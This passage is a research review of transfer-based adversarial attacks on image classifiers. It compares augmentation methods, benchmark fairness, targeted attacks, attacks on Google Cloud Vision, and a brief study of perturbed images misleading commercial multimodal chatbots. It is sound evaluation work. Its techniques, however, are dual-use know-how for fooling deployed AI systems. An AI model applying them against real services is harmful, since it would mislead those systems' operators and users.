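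Adding more augmentations didn't always help. One defence passes each image through a separate network meant to remove the perturbation. Against it, the 33-method attack succeeded 55.8% of the time, almost the same as DI, SI and TI alone (54.9%), while the smaller subset reached 65.3% and the VMI attack 80.0%. At a budget of 24, the smaller subset averaged 94.9% from Inception-v3, compared with 95.1% for greyscale with DI, SI and TI, which used a third as many copies. However, most success rates at that budget are so high that there is little room for improvement.

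### Separate copies or one long chain?

In these *parallel* mixtures, each augmentation gets its own copies of the image, and the attack averages all the gradients. The alternative is *serial* composition, in which each augmentation alters the output of the one before, so the order matters. If the attacker converts a picture to greyscale and then applies CutMix, the pasted rectangle is in colour, but in the reverse order the whole picture is grey.

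Yun and colleagues applied the same set of augmentations in parallel and in series, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The average success rate was 88.9% in parallel and 26.1% in series. In the *Admix* comparison, plain MI-FGSM with the same surrogate averaged 40.6% on ordinary victims and 10.7% on adversarially trained ones, so the long serial chain may have been no better than using no augmentation.

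Yun and colleagues suggest that chaining augmentations damages the images too much. Inception-v3 classified 82.4% of the parallel copies correctly before any attack, but only 21.0% of the serial ones. If each altered copy stands in for another network, the serial attack was mostly attacking networks that already misclassified the clean image.

Research on ordinary training uses the same kind of measurement. In *Affinity and Diversity*, Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020) define an augmentation's *affinity* as an ordinarily trained network's accuracy on altered images minus its accuracy on clean ones. An affinity of zero means the alteration doesn't change the network's accuracy. They define *diversity* as the final training loss of a network trained with the augmentation, reasoning that more varied data is harder to fit. They measured both for more than 200 augmentations on each of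 two datasets. Neither measure alone predicted how much an augmentation helped. Among augmentations with similar diversity, those with higher affinity helped more, and among those with similar affinity, more diversity generally helped. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024), other experiments also found that networks benefit most when both are high.

Attacks seem to involve a similar trade-off, but training can probably tolerate more distortion. On CIFAR-10, rotating half the images by 45 degrees had an affinity below −15 points, but networks trained with it gained more than 2 points of accuracy. A network can learn to recognize rotated images during training, while a surrogate can't learn during an attack. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found a similar limit when they varied how far the image generator could depart from the original. Transfer mostly improved up to a strength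 of 0.7 and then fell on every victim.

Short chains can still work well. The usual combination of DI, SI and TI is serial, and AITL applies its chosen alterations one after another. Yuan and colleagues report that AITL beat a combination of earlier attacks by an average of 15.88 points against eleven defences. However, they trained its predictor on measured success against other networks, so an attacker needs more than one surrogate to build it. The 26.1% result is therefore evidence only against long chains of strong alterations.

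### More kinds or more copies?

Each method in the parallel mixtures supplies about five copies per step, so adding methods also adds gradients. The best subset of the 48 uses 33 times as many copies as DI, SI and TI, and takes about 40 seconds per image instead of 0.7. Some of its advantage could come from averaging more gradients.

Two results from Yun and colleagues suggest that variety matters more. First, when they used a random 30 of the 165 copies, the attack ran about seven times faster and transferred roughly as well. The best subset of the seven also uses 30 copies. If "roughly as well" means within a point or so, drawing the same number of copies from more kinds of alteration gains about 3 points on ordinary victims and 6 on adversarially trained ones. Second, they report that giving the existing attacks more copies barely improved them. They give no success rates for either test.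 They also don't say whether the attack drew a new set of 30 at each step, which would let it use most of the 165 kinds of copy over ten steps.

The VMI row in the table supports the same conclusion. VMI uses 105 copies and does slightly worse than greyscale with ten.

However, when Yun and colleagues combined Gaussian noise with DI, SI and TI, using 165 copies as in their largest mixture, the success rate was only slightly below that of the best subset of the seven. Noise is a single kind of alteration, but every noisy copy is different, whereas extra SI copies are darker and darker versions of the same image. Liu, Zhu and colleagues likewise found that, within one attack, transfer stopped improving after five scaled copies but kept improving as they added generated pictures. Extra copies seem to help when each one adds something new, whether or not it comes from a different augmentation.

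### The brightness study

An earlier paper, *Random Transformation of Image Brightness for Adversarial Attack* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), appears to contradict some of this. Yang and colleagues say that random erasing and Gaussian noise had little effect on transfer, whereas in the later study random erasing added 3.1 points and noise came close to one of the best mixtures. They had more success multiplying the image's brightness by a random factor between 1/16 and 1 at about half of the steps. This is much like SI, except that it uses one copy per step instead of five. From Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, it raised the success rate of MI-FGSM from 48.1% to 71.4%, slightly above DI's 69.6%.

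The disagreement over random erasing may be small. Yun and colleagues also found that single augmentations weren't competitive without DI, SI and TI, and a gain of 3 points might count as "little effect". Yang and colleagues mention the two augmentations in one sentence, without giving numbers, noise levels or rectangle sizes, so we can't tell how large the difference is.

For noise, the number of copies is a more likely explanation. The gradient of one noisy copy depends partly on that draw of noise, and only averaging over many draws removes this dependence. The brightness attack uses one copy per step, so it averages over at most ten draws, while the later experiment used 165 copies at every step. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) had already found that averaging the gradient over noisy copies improves transfer. Dimming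 may need less averaging because it changes only one number, while noise changes every pixel value independently.

In the brightness study, too, adding another augmentation didn't always help. When Yang and colleagues applied dimming and DI to the same copy, perturbations made on Inception-ResNet-v2 fooled one adversarially trained victim 51.1% of the time, compared with 36.6% for DI alone. But the rate fell from 80.6% to 77.6% on the ordinary victim Inception-v3, and from 98.0% to 89.6% on the surrogate itself. With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, adding dimming to DI made almost no difference on ordinary victims.

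## How large are the gains when attacks are compared on equal terms?

Nearly all the success rates cited so far come from the people who designed the attacks. They chose the images, the victim models and the rival attacks, and they often let their own attack use more gradients per step. Several groups have since tested many attacks under the same conditions. Augmentation usually still helps, but the size of the gain and the ranking of the attacks depend heavily on the conditions chosen.

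### The 2026 benchmark

The broadest comparison is the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which includes 19 attacks that transform the image. Each attack uses ResNet-50 to perturb the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten steps, with a budget of 16. The benchmark then tests the resulting images on eight ordinarily trained networks (four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, and four transformers) and five defences. The defences are an adversarially trained network, randomised smoothing, and three methods that try to clean the image before classifying it. The best known of these three, DiffPure, adds noise and then removes it with an image generator.

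The first column of figures below is the published average over all 13. The second is the average of the published rates for the seven ordinary victims other than ResNet-50, and the third is the average for the five defences.

| Attack | All 13 | Ordinary victims | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| TI | 38.8% | 31.1% | 37.7% |
| SI | 47.9% | 48.5% | 36.5% |
| DI | 49.6% | 50.9% | 38.1% |
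| Admix | 56.6% | 61.1% | 41.7% |
| Diversity ensemble | 68.1% | 76.4% | 50.2% |
| BSR | 74.0% | 84.5% | 54.3% |
| DeCoWA | 74.4% | 81.8% | 60.5% |
| L2T | 76.4% | 85.5% | 59.2% |
| MEF (no transformations) | 77.5% | 86.7% | 60.3% |
| OPS | 91.2% | 96.5% | 82.0% |

The published average overstates how well the weaker attacks transfer, because it includes the surrogate, ResNet-50, which almost every attack fools. Without ResNet-50, the average success rate is about 33.1% for MI-FGSM, 45.6% for DI and 90.4% for OPS. DI's random resizing therefore adds about 12 points to MI-FGSM, and OPS adds about 57.

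Later attacks have not always improved on earlier ones. The diversity ensemble, an early extension of DI by Zou and colleagues, averages gradients over copies of the input resized by different amounts. Of the 15 later transformation attacks in the benchmark, seven score lower than the diversity ensemble and one ties with it. ATTA, which trains a second network to find the most damaging alterations, averages 40.2%, less than 2 points above MI-FGSM and well below DI. Wang and colleagues think such results went unnoticed because researchers left relevant baselines out of their comparisons.

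TI barely changes the overall average success rate because its gains and losses cancel out. Against DiffPure, a defence, it raises MI-FGSM's success rate from 13.3% to 32.3%. Against Swin, a transformer, it lowers the rate from 28.1% to 19.0%, and it also does worse than MI-FGSM on two of the other three transformers. Whether TI appears to help therefore depends on whether it is tested against defences or transformers.

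BSR and DeCoWA have almost the same average, but BSR is ahead on ordinary victims and DeCoWA on defences. A different mix of victims could put either one first. Small gaps are also unreliable with 1,000 images, since a success rate of 75% on one victim has a margin of error of nearly 3 points.

MEF (maximin expected flatness) samples points close to the current perturbed image and looks for a perturbation that still works at the worst of them, without resizing, cutting or bending the image. It beats every transformation attack except OPS, although its lead over L2T is only 1.1 points. Its samples are still altered copies of the image, made with tiny random changes, so its results show only that the copies needn't look like the ones people use in training. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing attacks from different families directly, partly because an attacker can often combine them.

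### Unequal computation

All the attacks in the benchmark take ten steps, but the amount of computation per step varies widely. With their usual settings, DI calculates one gradient per step, Admix 15, BSR 20 and OPS 26. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many recent attacks do well by using more computation, and they ask future papers to report how much they use. Their own tables don't include this, and they give the settings of each attack only in their published code.

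This matters most for OPS. Guo and colleagues, who introduced it, attacked a vision transformer from ResNet-18 and succeeded 58.7% of the time with 260 gradients and 76.3% with 9,010. In the benchmark, OPS fools the vision transformer 90.6% of the time from ResNet-50. The change of surrogate probably doesn't fully explain the higher rate, because SIA, BSR and DeCoWA score only 4 to 13 points higher in the benchmark than in Guo and colleagues' tests, while OPS scores 32 points higher than it did with 260 gradients. The benchmark may have run OPS with far more than its default number of copies. We can't tell how much of OPS's lead comes from its design until someone reports how the success rate of each of these attacks varies with computation.

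The number of steps also favors some attacks over others. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, found that momentum attacks reached their best transfer within ten steps and could then get worse, while other kinds of attack often needed more steps. Stopping every attack at ten steps therefore measures MI-FGSM near its peak but may stop some other attacks too early. They recommend plotting success against the number of steps instead of choosing one number in advance.

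### Equal numbers of gradients

In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) equalized computation by allowing each combination of augmentations and momentum one altered copy per step for 100 steps. Each of ten networks served in turn as the surrogate, with the other nine as victims. The perturbation budget was 8 instead of the usual 16. Every victim classified all 5,000 photographs correctly before the attack.

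Plain I-FGSM fooled the victims 8.4% of the time on average. The best combination fooled them 57.6% of the time, using DI, TI, random noise, random removal of patches from the perturbation, and a variant of Nesterov momentum. Some of the 49-point gain comes from momentum, but none comes from calculating more gradients. This is strong evidence that the benefit of augmentation does not come only from extra computation.

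The type of momentum hardly mattered. Replacing the Nesterov variant with ordinary Nesterov momentum or MI-FGSM's plain momentum changed the average by at most 0.04 points. The improvement Lin and colleagues saw from Nesterov momentum may therefore have come from faster progress in a short attack. Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary Nesterov momentum beat plain momentum only at the beginning of an attack.

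Adding SI to the best combination lowered its success rate to 56.9%, and adding Admix lowered it to 55.9%. Li and colleagues suspect that scaling or mixing an image, on top of removing patches from the perturbation, distorts it too much. They also used default settings throughout and only one copy per step, so SI could not average over several brightness levels as it normally does. The result therefore applies to SI and Admix with one copy per step, and both may still be useful with more copies.

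Li and colleagues then examined three attacks that calculate many gradients per step but whose success had been attributed to something other than input augmentation and gradient averaging. One was variance tuning (VT), the technique behind VMI, which corrects the main gradient with gradients from 20 noisy copies of the image. An attack that only averaged the gradients of noisy copies transferred better than VT with the same number of gradients. The same happened with the other two attacks, and Li and colleagues concluded that the important ingredient may be "input augmentation and gradient averaging, instead of what were claimed".

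A weak baseline can also make an unrelated idea look better than it is. One attack in their study, NAA, targets the internal signals that matter most to the surrogate's decision. Adding it to I-FGSM raised the average success rate from 8.4% to 27.4%, but adding it to the best combination lowered the rate slightly, from 57.6% to 57.4%. Perhaps NAA and augmentation fix the same problem, so an attacker who already uses one gains little from the other.

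Zhao and colleagues gave every attack the same number of copies in each comparison and varied that number between comparisons. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, VT had a success rate of 68.6% with its usual 20 copies. DI's rate was lower with one copy (65.4%) but higher with 20 (76.5%). The researchers concluded that DI, the oldest of the five augmentation attacks they compared, was the best. TI came second and Admix did very badly.

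The extra 11 points for DI seem to contradict Yun and colleagues, who reported that giving existing attacks more copies barely improved them. Momentum could explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues reduced each attack to its main technique, so their DI didn't use momentum. Yun and colleagues' attacks used momentum, which already averages the gradients of copies from different steps, so extra copies may help less.

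Reducing attacks to their main technique also removes Admix's scaled copies, leaving only the mixing. This makes the comparison a fair test of mixing, but not of Admix as people use it.

TI ranks far higher here than in the 2026 benchmark, probably because the name refers to two different attacks. In the benchmark, TI blurs a single gradient. Li and colleagues shifted the image instead, because they found that this worked better. Zhao and colleagues gave TI several altered copies, so they evidently shifted the image too. Perturbations made on ResNet-50 with their version fooled VGG-19 96.1% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the plain iterative attack. In the benchmark, the blurred version added nothing to MI-FGSM on VGG-16. The two comparisons use different baselines, but they support the earlier suspicion that blurring the gradient is a poor substitute for shifting the image.

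Zhao and colleagues attribute their ranking to the diversity of the copies. They measure diversity by how much each alteration changes the surrogate's score for its top-scoring class, and get 0.23 for DI, 0.0017 for TI and −0.035 for Admix. The paper that introduced SIA also found that diversity predicted transfer, but it measured how different the copies looked, and by that measure Admix was the most diverse of five attacks and DI was near the bottom. Each measure broadly fits its own study's ranking, but the two put DI and Admix in opposite order. Zhao and colleagues' measure also doesn't fit all their results. VT scores lower on it than SI but transferred better from ResNet-50 to all four ordinary victims.

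### Which networks, and which errors count

Early papers mostly tested whether attacks transferred from one convolutional network to another. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) tested 12 attacks on 18 models of four types and found that the ranking of the attacks changed and that earlier work had often overestimated transfer. No single adversarial example fooled all the popular models.

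The success rate also depends on the surrogate. Li and colleagues' best combination succeeded 67.3% of the time when the surrogate was a vision transformer and 41.4% when it was Inception-v3. Inception-v3, the usual surrogate in the early augmentation papers, was the worst of the ten surrogates.

They also found that many papers feed perturbed images straight into the victim, although deployed classifiers usually resize and crop their input first. Restoring this step lowered the average success rate of I-FGSM perturbations made on ResNet-50 from 13.8% to 12.2%. Wang and colleagues recommend saving each image as a PNG or JPG before testing it, because some researchers take a similar shortcut and test images with fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file can't store.

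Counting errors that the victim would have made anyway may be the most misleading choice. In the benchmark, even plain I-FGSM "fools" the adversarially trained network 39.7% of the time, and the least successful untargeted attack of any family succeeds 38.4% of the time. The network therefore probably misclassifies more than a third of the clean photographs. If it gets 38% of them wrong and no perturbation corrects a wrong answer, then MI-FGSM, with a success rate of 40.6%, changed about 4% of the correct answers. DI, at 41.4%, changed about 5%, and OPS, whose 60.9% is the highest rate of any transformation attack, changed about 37%.

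Zhao and colleagues report accuracy on clean images, so the same check can be made without guessing. One of their adversarially trained networks misclassified 22.2% of the clean images, 22.1% of those perturbed with the plain iterative attack and 22.9% of those perturbed with DI. So nearly all of DI's apparent success on that network comes from mistakes the network makes without any attack. Results on a second adversarially trained network were similar. A third was much easier to fool, with an error rate of 61.2% under the plain attack, but DI added only 1.1 points. On VGG-19, which was trained normally, DI raised the rate from 72.7% to 99.1%.

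These results are hard to reconcile with the success rates above 90% that earlier papers reported against adversarially trained victims. But "adversarially trained" covers networks trained in very different ways. Most of the older victims were trained with a 2018 method called ensemble adversarial training, in which the network learns from one-step perturbations computed on other, fixed networks. Stronger methods compute perturbations in several steps against the network's own current weights, so they keep targeting the weaknesses that remain.

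Kurakin and colleagues' one-step training gave almost no protection against iterative attacks, which suggests why the difference matters. An ensemble-trained network may similarly have learned to resist the rough, one-step perturbations it saw, but not the smoother ones that DI, TI and SI produce. The benchmark's adversarially trained network also has a high clean error, which would fit stronger training, since that usually reduces accuracy. This is an inference, because none of these comparisons tested the two kinds of network side by side for this purpose.

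Results vary widely even among the older victims. In the *Admix* comparison, DI perturbations made on Inception-v3 fooled three ensemble-trained networks 15.8% of the time on average. In *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), three networks of this kind had error rates of 41.5%, 38.5% and 25.1% on DI images made on the same surrogate. These rates are calculated from the reported accuracies, so they include mistakes the networks would make without an attack, which could explain part of the gap.

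### The same attack in different set-ups

The measured gain can depend on which images are counted. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) added DI to MI-FGSM on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested four victims. DI added an average of 14.6 points over all images and 18.0 over only the images that each victim had classified correctly before the attack.

The choice of software library made a larger difference. MI-FGSM, run from the same adversarially trained ResNet-50 against the same Swin transformer, succeeded 68.6% of the time in one library and 42.2% in another. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source, the rates were 40.9% and 23.9%. The libraries have different defaults for the number of steps, the step size and the preparation of the input, so two people can run an attack with the same name and budget and get very different results.

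Jiang and Chen advise readers to compare only differences within a table, where the library and settings stay the same. This partly helps, but the differences also vary from table to table. When perturbations were transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 to Swin, DI added 13.2 points in Jiang and Chen's first library, 0.2 in their second, and 17.2 in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues maintain the second library, TransferAttack, and used it for their benchmark. The table compares the two sets of results from it, again for an ordinary ResNet-50 and a Swin victim.

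| Attack | Wang and colleagues | Jiang and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 28.1% | 23.9% |
| with DI | 45.3% | 24.1% |
| Admix | 58.2% | 25.6% |
| SSA | 75.7% | 22.9% |
| SIA | 83.6% | 25.2% |
| BSR | 84.7% | 25.5% |

SIA improves on MI-FGSM by 55.5 points in the benchmark but by only 1.3 in Jiang and Chen's run. All ten attacks in that run, without DI, succeeded between 21.8% and 25.6% of the time. Jiang and Chen counted all images, including photographs that Swin would have misclassified anyway, so the perturbations may hardly have transferred.

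The libraries' different defaults can't explain this gap, since both columns come from the same library. Jiang and Chen used one of the larger versions of Swin, which may be harder to fool. The surrogates may also have quite different weights, even though both are called ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues note that a widely used collection of pretrained networks now includes ResNets trained with stronger augmentation, and that these are more robust than the old versions. Running the old and new versions as surrogates, with everything else fixed, would show whether the weights explain the gap.

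## Does augmentation help with chosen wrong labels and with commercial systems?

Most of the results so far come from untargeted attacks on published networks. Two harder tests are targeted attacks and attacks on commercial systems, whose design and training images the attacker doesn't know.

### Why one chosen label is harder

Suppose the surrogate and the victim both score a photograph 10 for "cat", 8 for "dog" and 1 for "truck", and the attacker wants the label "truck". On the surrogate, the perturbation lowers "cat" to 2 and raises "truck" to 12. If only half of each change carries over to the victim, its scores are 6 for "cat", 6.5 for "truck" and still 8 for "dog". The victim then labels the photograph "dog", so the perturbation succeeds as an untargeted attack but not as a targeted one.

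A team in the 2017 NIPS competition made targeted perturbations on single networks in ten steps and tried them on 1,000 images against many other networks. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the perturbations lowered the other networks' accuracy but almost never made them give the chosen label.

The difficulty also depends on which label the attacker chooses. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, ranked the 1,000 ImageNet classes by the probability the network assigned to each for the clean image. Their best attack succeeded 83.8% of the time when the target was the second-ranked class and 52.8% when it was the last. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the rates were 89.9% for the second-ranked class and 25.1% for the last.

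They suggest that targeted transfer needs features of the target class that many networks share, while an untargeted attack can succeed by disturbing details that people wouldn't notice. When they removed the limit on perturbation size, the images began to show recognisable parts of the target class.

### With and without resizing

Zhao and colleagues tested DI, TI and momentum separately and together, and the combination of all three worked best. DI alone substantially improved the transfer of targeted attacks, while TI or momentum alone hardly improved on the original poor results.

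Byun, Cho and colleagues (2022) make a similar comparison in *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input*. Every attack used momentum, TI, 300 steps and a perturbation budget of 16. The table shows each attack's targeted success rate, averaged over seven ordinarily trained victim models.

| Added to momentum and TI | ResNet-50 as surrogate | Inception-v3 as surrogate | Seconds per image (ResNet-50) |
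|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.1% | 0.1% | 2.3 |
| ATTA | 5.4% | 0.3% | 14.1 |
| DI | 34.4% | 3.7% | 2.7 |
| DI, resized back to normal | 49.0% | 5.1% | 2.3 |
| Object-based diverse inputs | 68.3% | 21.6% | 6.0 |

In the untargeted benchmark, DI added about 12 percentage points to the success rate of a momentum attack that already worked a third of the time. Here, the attack barely works without some alteration of the image, and DI multiplies its success rate by 11 while adding almost no time.

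Zhao and colleagues think DI beats TI because it draws a new random size and position at every step, while TI applies the same blur each time. Byun and colleagues similarly attribute ATTA's poor result to its reuse of one fixed transformation. But fixed alterations can help too. SI always dims the image by the same factors, and when Byun and colleagues added it to the resized version of DI, the average from ResNet-50 rose from 49.0% to 62.2%. That attack calculated five gradients per step instead of one, and the resizing was still random, so SI might do much worse alone.

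### Why targeted attacks need hundreds of steps

Before this work, people usually ran targeted attacks for 20 steps or fewer, as they did untargeted ones. Zhao and colleagues found this was far too few. The table shows how often targeted attacks made on ResNet-50 with DI, TI and momentum succeeded against DenseNet-121, another convolutional network.

| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
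| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

With a step size of 2 and a budget of 16, a pixel value can reach its limit in eight steps. The attack spends the rest of its 300 steps revising which values should go up and which down, using a newly resized copy of the image at each step. Extra steps aren't enough by themselves, since the attack with no added transformation in Byun and colleagues' table also ran for 300.

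Other researchers reproduced the result. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) used the original code and got averages of 31.4%, 64.0% and 71.8% over five runs for the logit loss on the same pair.

The *logit* of a class is its raw score, before the network converts the scores into probabilities. The logit loss raises the target's score $z_t$, and its gradient with respect to $z_t$ is always −1. Cross-entropy raises the target's probability $p_t$, and its gradient with respect to $z_t$ is $-(1-p_t)$. When the surrogate gives the target class a probability of 99%, this gradient is a hundred times smaller than it was near the start. Zhao and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy stalls because its gradient vanishes.

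This can't be the whole explanation, because their attacks used momentum, which rescales every gradient to the same size. The full gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x J = -(1-p_t)\Big[\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{j\neq t} q_j\,\nabla_x z_j\Big], \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_t}.$$

Rescaling cancels the factor $1-p_t$, apart from rounding errors when $p_t$ is extremely close to 1, but the two losses still differ in gradient direction. Cross-entropy raises the target's score relative to its rivals' scores, weighting each rival by the probability the surrogate assigns to it, while the logit loss uses only the target's score. The target's closest rivals on the surrogate may not be its closest rivals on the victim, so lowering their scores could be wasted effort. In line with this explanation, Zhao and colleagues also found that the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares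 the target with its strongest rival, did consistently worse than the plain logit loss.

Stopping early can also change which method comes out ahead. In a test with several surrogates, a specialised targeted loss led cross-entropy by 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 steps, but cross-entropy led by 87.7% to 84.4% after 100.

### Painting the image on a pillow

Byun and colleagues designed object-based diverse inputs (ODI) for targeted attacks. They reasoned that people can recognise a picture printed on a mug or a cushion from many angles, so if a perturbed image really looks like the target class to a network, it should still look like it when printed on an object. At each step, the attacker:

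1. picks a package, a pillow or a book at random and gives it a random plain colour,
2. pastes the current perturbed image onto its surface,
3. chooses a random camera angle, distance and lighting,
4. renders the object in front of a background of random pixels,
5. calculates the surrogate's gradient for this rendering and traces it back to the flat image.

The last step is possible because the rendering software is differentiable. Athalye and colleagues had used similar renderings to design real objects, but here the object is used only to compute the perturbation, and the image given to the victim model doesn't include the pillow.

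ODI makes one copy per step. From ResNet-50, it transferred better on average than resized DI with SI (68.3% against 62.2%) and took about half as long. Its lead was largest on the victim models that were hardest to transfer to. Against Inception-v3, the success rate was 0.3% with no resizing, 10.5% with DI, 32.4% with resized DI and 67.4% with ODI.

In ablations, Byun and colleagues traced the source of the gain by varying how far the camera could turn in each direction, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and the pillow as the only object. The results are averages over the seven ordinary victim models.

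| Maximum camera angle | 5° | 15° | 25° | 35° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted success | 5.8% | 13.1% | 18.7% | 21.1% | 19.7% |

At 5 degrees, ODI is hardly better than resized DI, which averages 5.1% from the same surrogate. So printing the image on an object adds very little unless the viewpoint changes a lot. Distance matters less, though keeping it fixed lowered the average from 21.1% to 15.6%. The background barely matters, since even a plain black one gave 19.4%.

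Byun and colleagues suggest that success falls beyond 35 degrees because the perturbation overfits to how the surrogate processes drastic changes. Success may also fall because too little of the picture remains visible. Liu and colleagues likewise had to limit the tilt in their stretching attack.

The choice of object made a large difference. For perturbations made on DenseNet-121 and tested on Inception-v3, a ball gave a success rate of 17.1% and a book 52.8%. Using the package, pillow and book together gave 53.5%, but adding a cup, a T-shirt and the ball lowered this to 48.8%. As with Yun and colleagues' mixtures, more variety helps only if the additions are good ones. If Byun and colleagues chose the three objects from results like these, the final rates may be slightly inflated, because they were measured on the same victim models.

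ODI also worked on face verification, where a network decides whether two photographs show the same person. It raised the success rate of attacks that pass one person off as another by 12.6 to 14.0 percentage points over resized DI on three victim networks. Adversarially trained image classifiers remained very hard to fool. In attacks computed on ResNet-50 and tested on two of these classifiers, DI never produced the target label, and ODI produced it 0.7% and 1.7% of the time.

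### The targeted results in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 300 steps with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, in the same benchmark as their untargeted tests. The first column of figures below is the average over the seven ordinary victim models other than ResNet-50. The second is their published average, which also includes the surrogate and five defences.

| Attack | Designed for | Ordinary victims | All 13 |
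|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | any wrong label | 77.6% | 56.6% |
| Everywhere | chosen label | 54.0% | 41.3% |
| Clean feature mixup | chosen label | 47.6% | 37.7% |
| BSR | any wrong label | 27.0% | 23.6% |
| DeCoWA | any wrong label | 25.9% | 23.8% |
| OPS | any wrong label | 23.7% | 37.7% |
| ODI | chosen label | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Self-universality | chosen label | 5.4% | 10.8% |

The Everywhere attack cuts the image into many small regions and joins them into one input, so that the perturbation covers every area a network might use. *Clean feature mixup* works like Admix, but inside the network. It randomly mixes the surrogate's internal signals for the perturbed image with those from unperturbed images. Wang and colleagues say this mixing keeps the perturbation from overfitting to the surrogate's own features.

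They say that transformations designed for targeted attacks generally do better than the others, and that Everywhere leads on nearly all models. Their figures don't support this, since L2T beats Everywhere on all seven ordinary victim models, and BSR and DeCoWA both beat ODI on average.

L2T is the exception among the untargeted methods. BSR fooled the ordinary victims 84.5% of the time when any wrong label would do, but its success rate drops by more than 57 points when the label is chosen in advance. L2T's drops by only about 8 points, from 85.5%. The difference might arise because L2T adjusts its choice of alterations as it runs, and 300 steps give it thirty times as long to learn. However, one table with one surrogate is weak evidence for this.

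The average for OPS looks wrong. Its published success rates are 45.2% against the adversarially trained network and 36.3% against randomised smoothing, while no other attack in the table exceeds 0.2% on either. Hitting a chosen label about twice as often on defended networks as on VGG-16 (19.7%) would be strange. Those two figures may include attacks that produced any wrong label, not just the chosen one. Comparing results on the undefended networks is safer.

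The other attacks nearly always fail against four of the five defences, and even L2T succeeds against them at most 2.9% of the time. The fifth defence uses a denoising network that is meant to remove the perturbation, but L2T gets past it 86.8% of the time.

*Self-universality* is the attack that relies most directly on random cropping. At each step, it takes a random crop of the perturbed image, pushes both the crop and the whole image towards the target class, and makes the surrogate's internal signals for the two more alike. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) introduced the attack and reported an average gain of 6% over ODI. In the benchmark, however, the attack does far worse than ODI. It fools the surrogate every time but the ordinary victims only 5.4% of the time, a clear case of overfitting despite the cropping.

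ODI does much worse in the benchmark than in its original paper. Byun and colleagues reported a 76.8% success rate from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, while the benchmark reports 21.3% with the same budget and number of steps. The logit attack falls from 62.7% in Zhao and colleagues' tests to 22.8% in the benchmark, where it fools even its own surrogate only 57.2% of the time. The newer, more robust ResNet weights that Wang and colleagues recommend could account for much of these drops, as they could in the untargeted comparisons.

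### Google Cloud Vision

Zhao and colleagues sent targeted adversarial images to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels the contents of photographs. They started from 100 photographs that the service had labelled correctly when unaltered. They made the adversarial images on four surrogates of different designs at once, using DI, TI, momentum and 300 steps.

The service returned up to ten labels, each with a confidence of at least 50%. Zhao and colleagues counted a targeted success if the target class appeared anywhere in the list, and an untargeted success if the true class was missing from it. The service's labels don't match the ImageNet classes exactly, so they treated classes with similar meanings as the same.

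| Loss | Chosen label appears | True label missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 7% | 51% |
| Logit | 18% | 51% |

The attack removed the correct label about half the time but produced the chosen wrong label less than a fifth of the time. The logit loss more than doubled the targeted rate without changing the untargeted rate. These rates are rough because the test used 100 photographs.

The definition of success matters a lot with a service like this. Zhao and colleagues' measure is lenient for targeted attacks, because the target only has to be one of up to ten labels, and strict for untargeted ones, because the true label has to be absent. A common alternative for untargeted attacks is to check whether the label differs from the clean image's label, but this can overstate success. If the service labels a clean photograph "dog" and the perturbed one "terrier", the label has changed but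 may still be correct.

Methods other than augmentation can also improve results on the service. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports a 22% improvement over a comparison method in targeted attacks on the service. At each step, the attack finds the small extra change that would weaken the perturbation most, then improves the perturbation with that change in place. An attacker can combine this method with DI or Admix, but it doesn't require resizing, cropping or mixing.

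### Models that describe images

Commercial chatbots that accept images answer in sentences instead of choosing from a list of labels. A targeted attacker can perturb one photograph so that the chatbot responds to it as it would to another. Testers must then decide how closely the response has to match to count as a success, so success rates aren't comparable with those for classifiers.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested such an attack on six commercial models, including GPT-5.4, with 100 pairs of photographs for each. Between 100 and 300 steps, the success rate rose on every model, and the average went from 69.5% to 85.5%. At 400 steps the rate fell on every model, to an average of 82.5%, and at 500 the average was 84.5%.

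Success on these models therefore seems to level off after a few hundred steps, roughly where Zhao and colleagues stopped with ordinary classifiers. The comparison varied only the number of steps, so it can't show how much of the 85.5% depends on altering the images.

### Augmentation or more surrogates?

An attacker who doesn't know the victim will often use several surrogates as well as augmentation, and the extra surrogates can greatly improve transfer. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with the logit loss and 100 steps, perturbations made on ResNet-50 alone caused Inception-v3 to output the chosen label 7.2% of the time, compared with 85.5% for perturbations made on five networks together. Both attacks used DI, so augmentation can't explain the difference. But the five networks included two close relatives of Inception-v3, which an attacker facing a commercial system can't count on having.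 When Zhao and colleagues used groups of surrogates with no such relatives, transfer still improved substantially over a single surrogate, and Inception-v3 was again the hardest victim.

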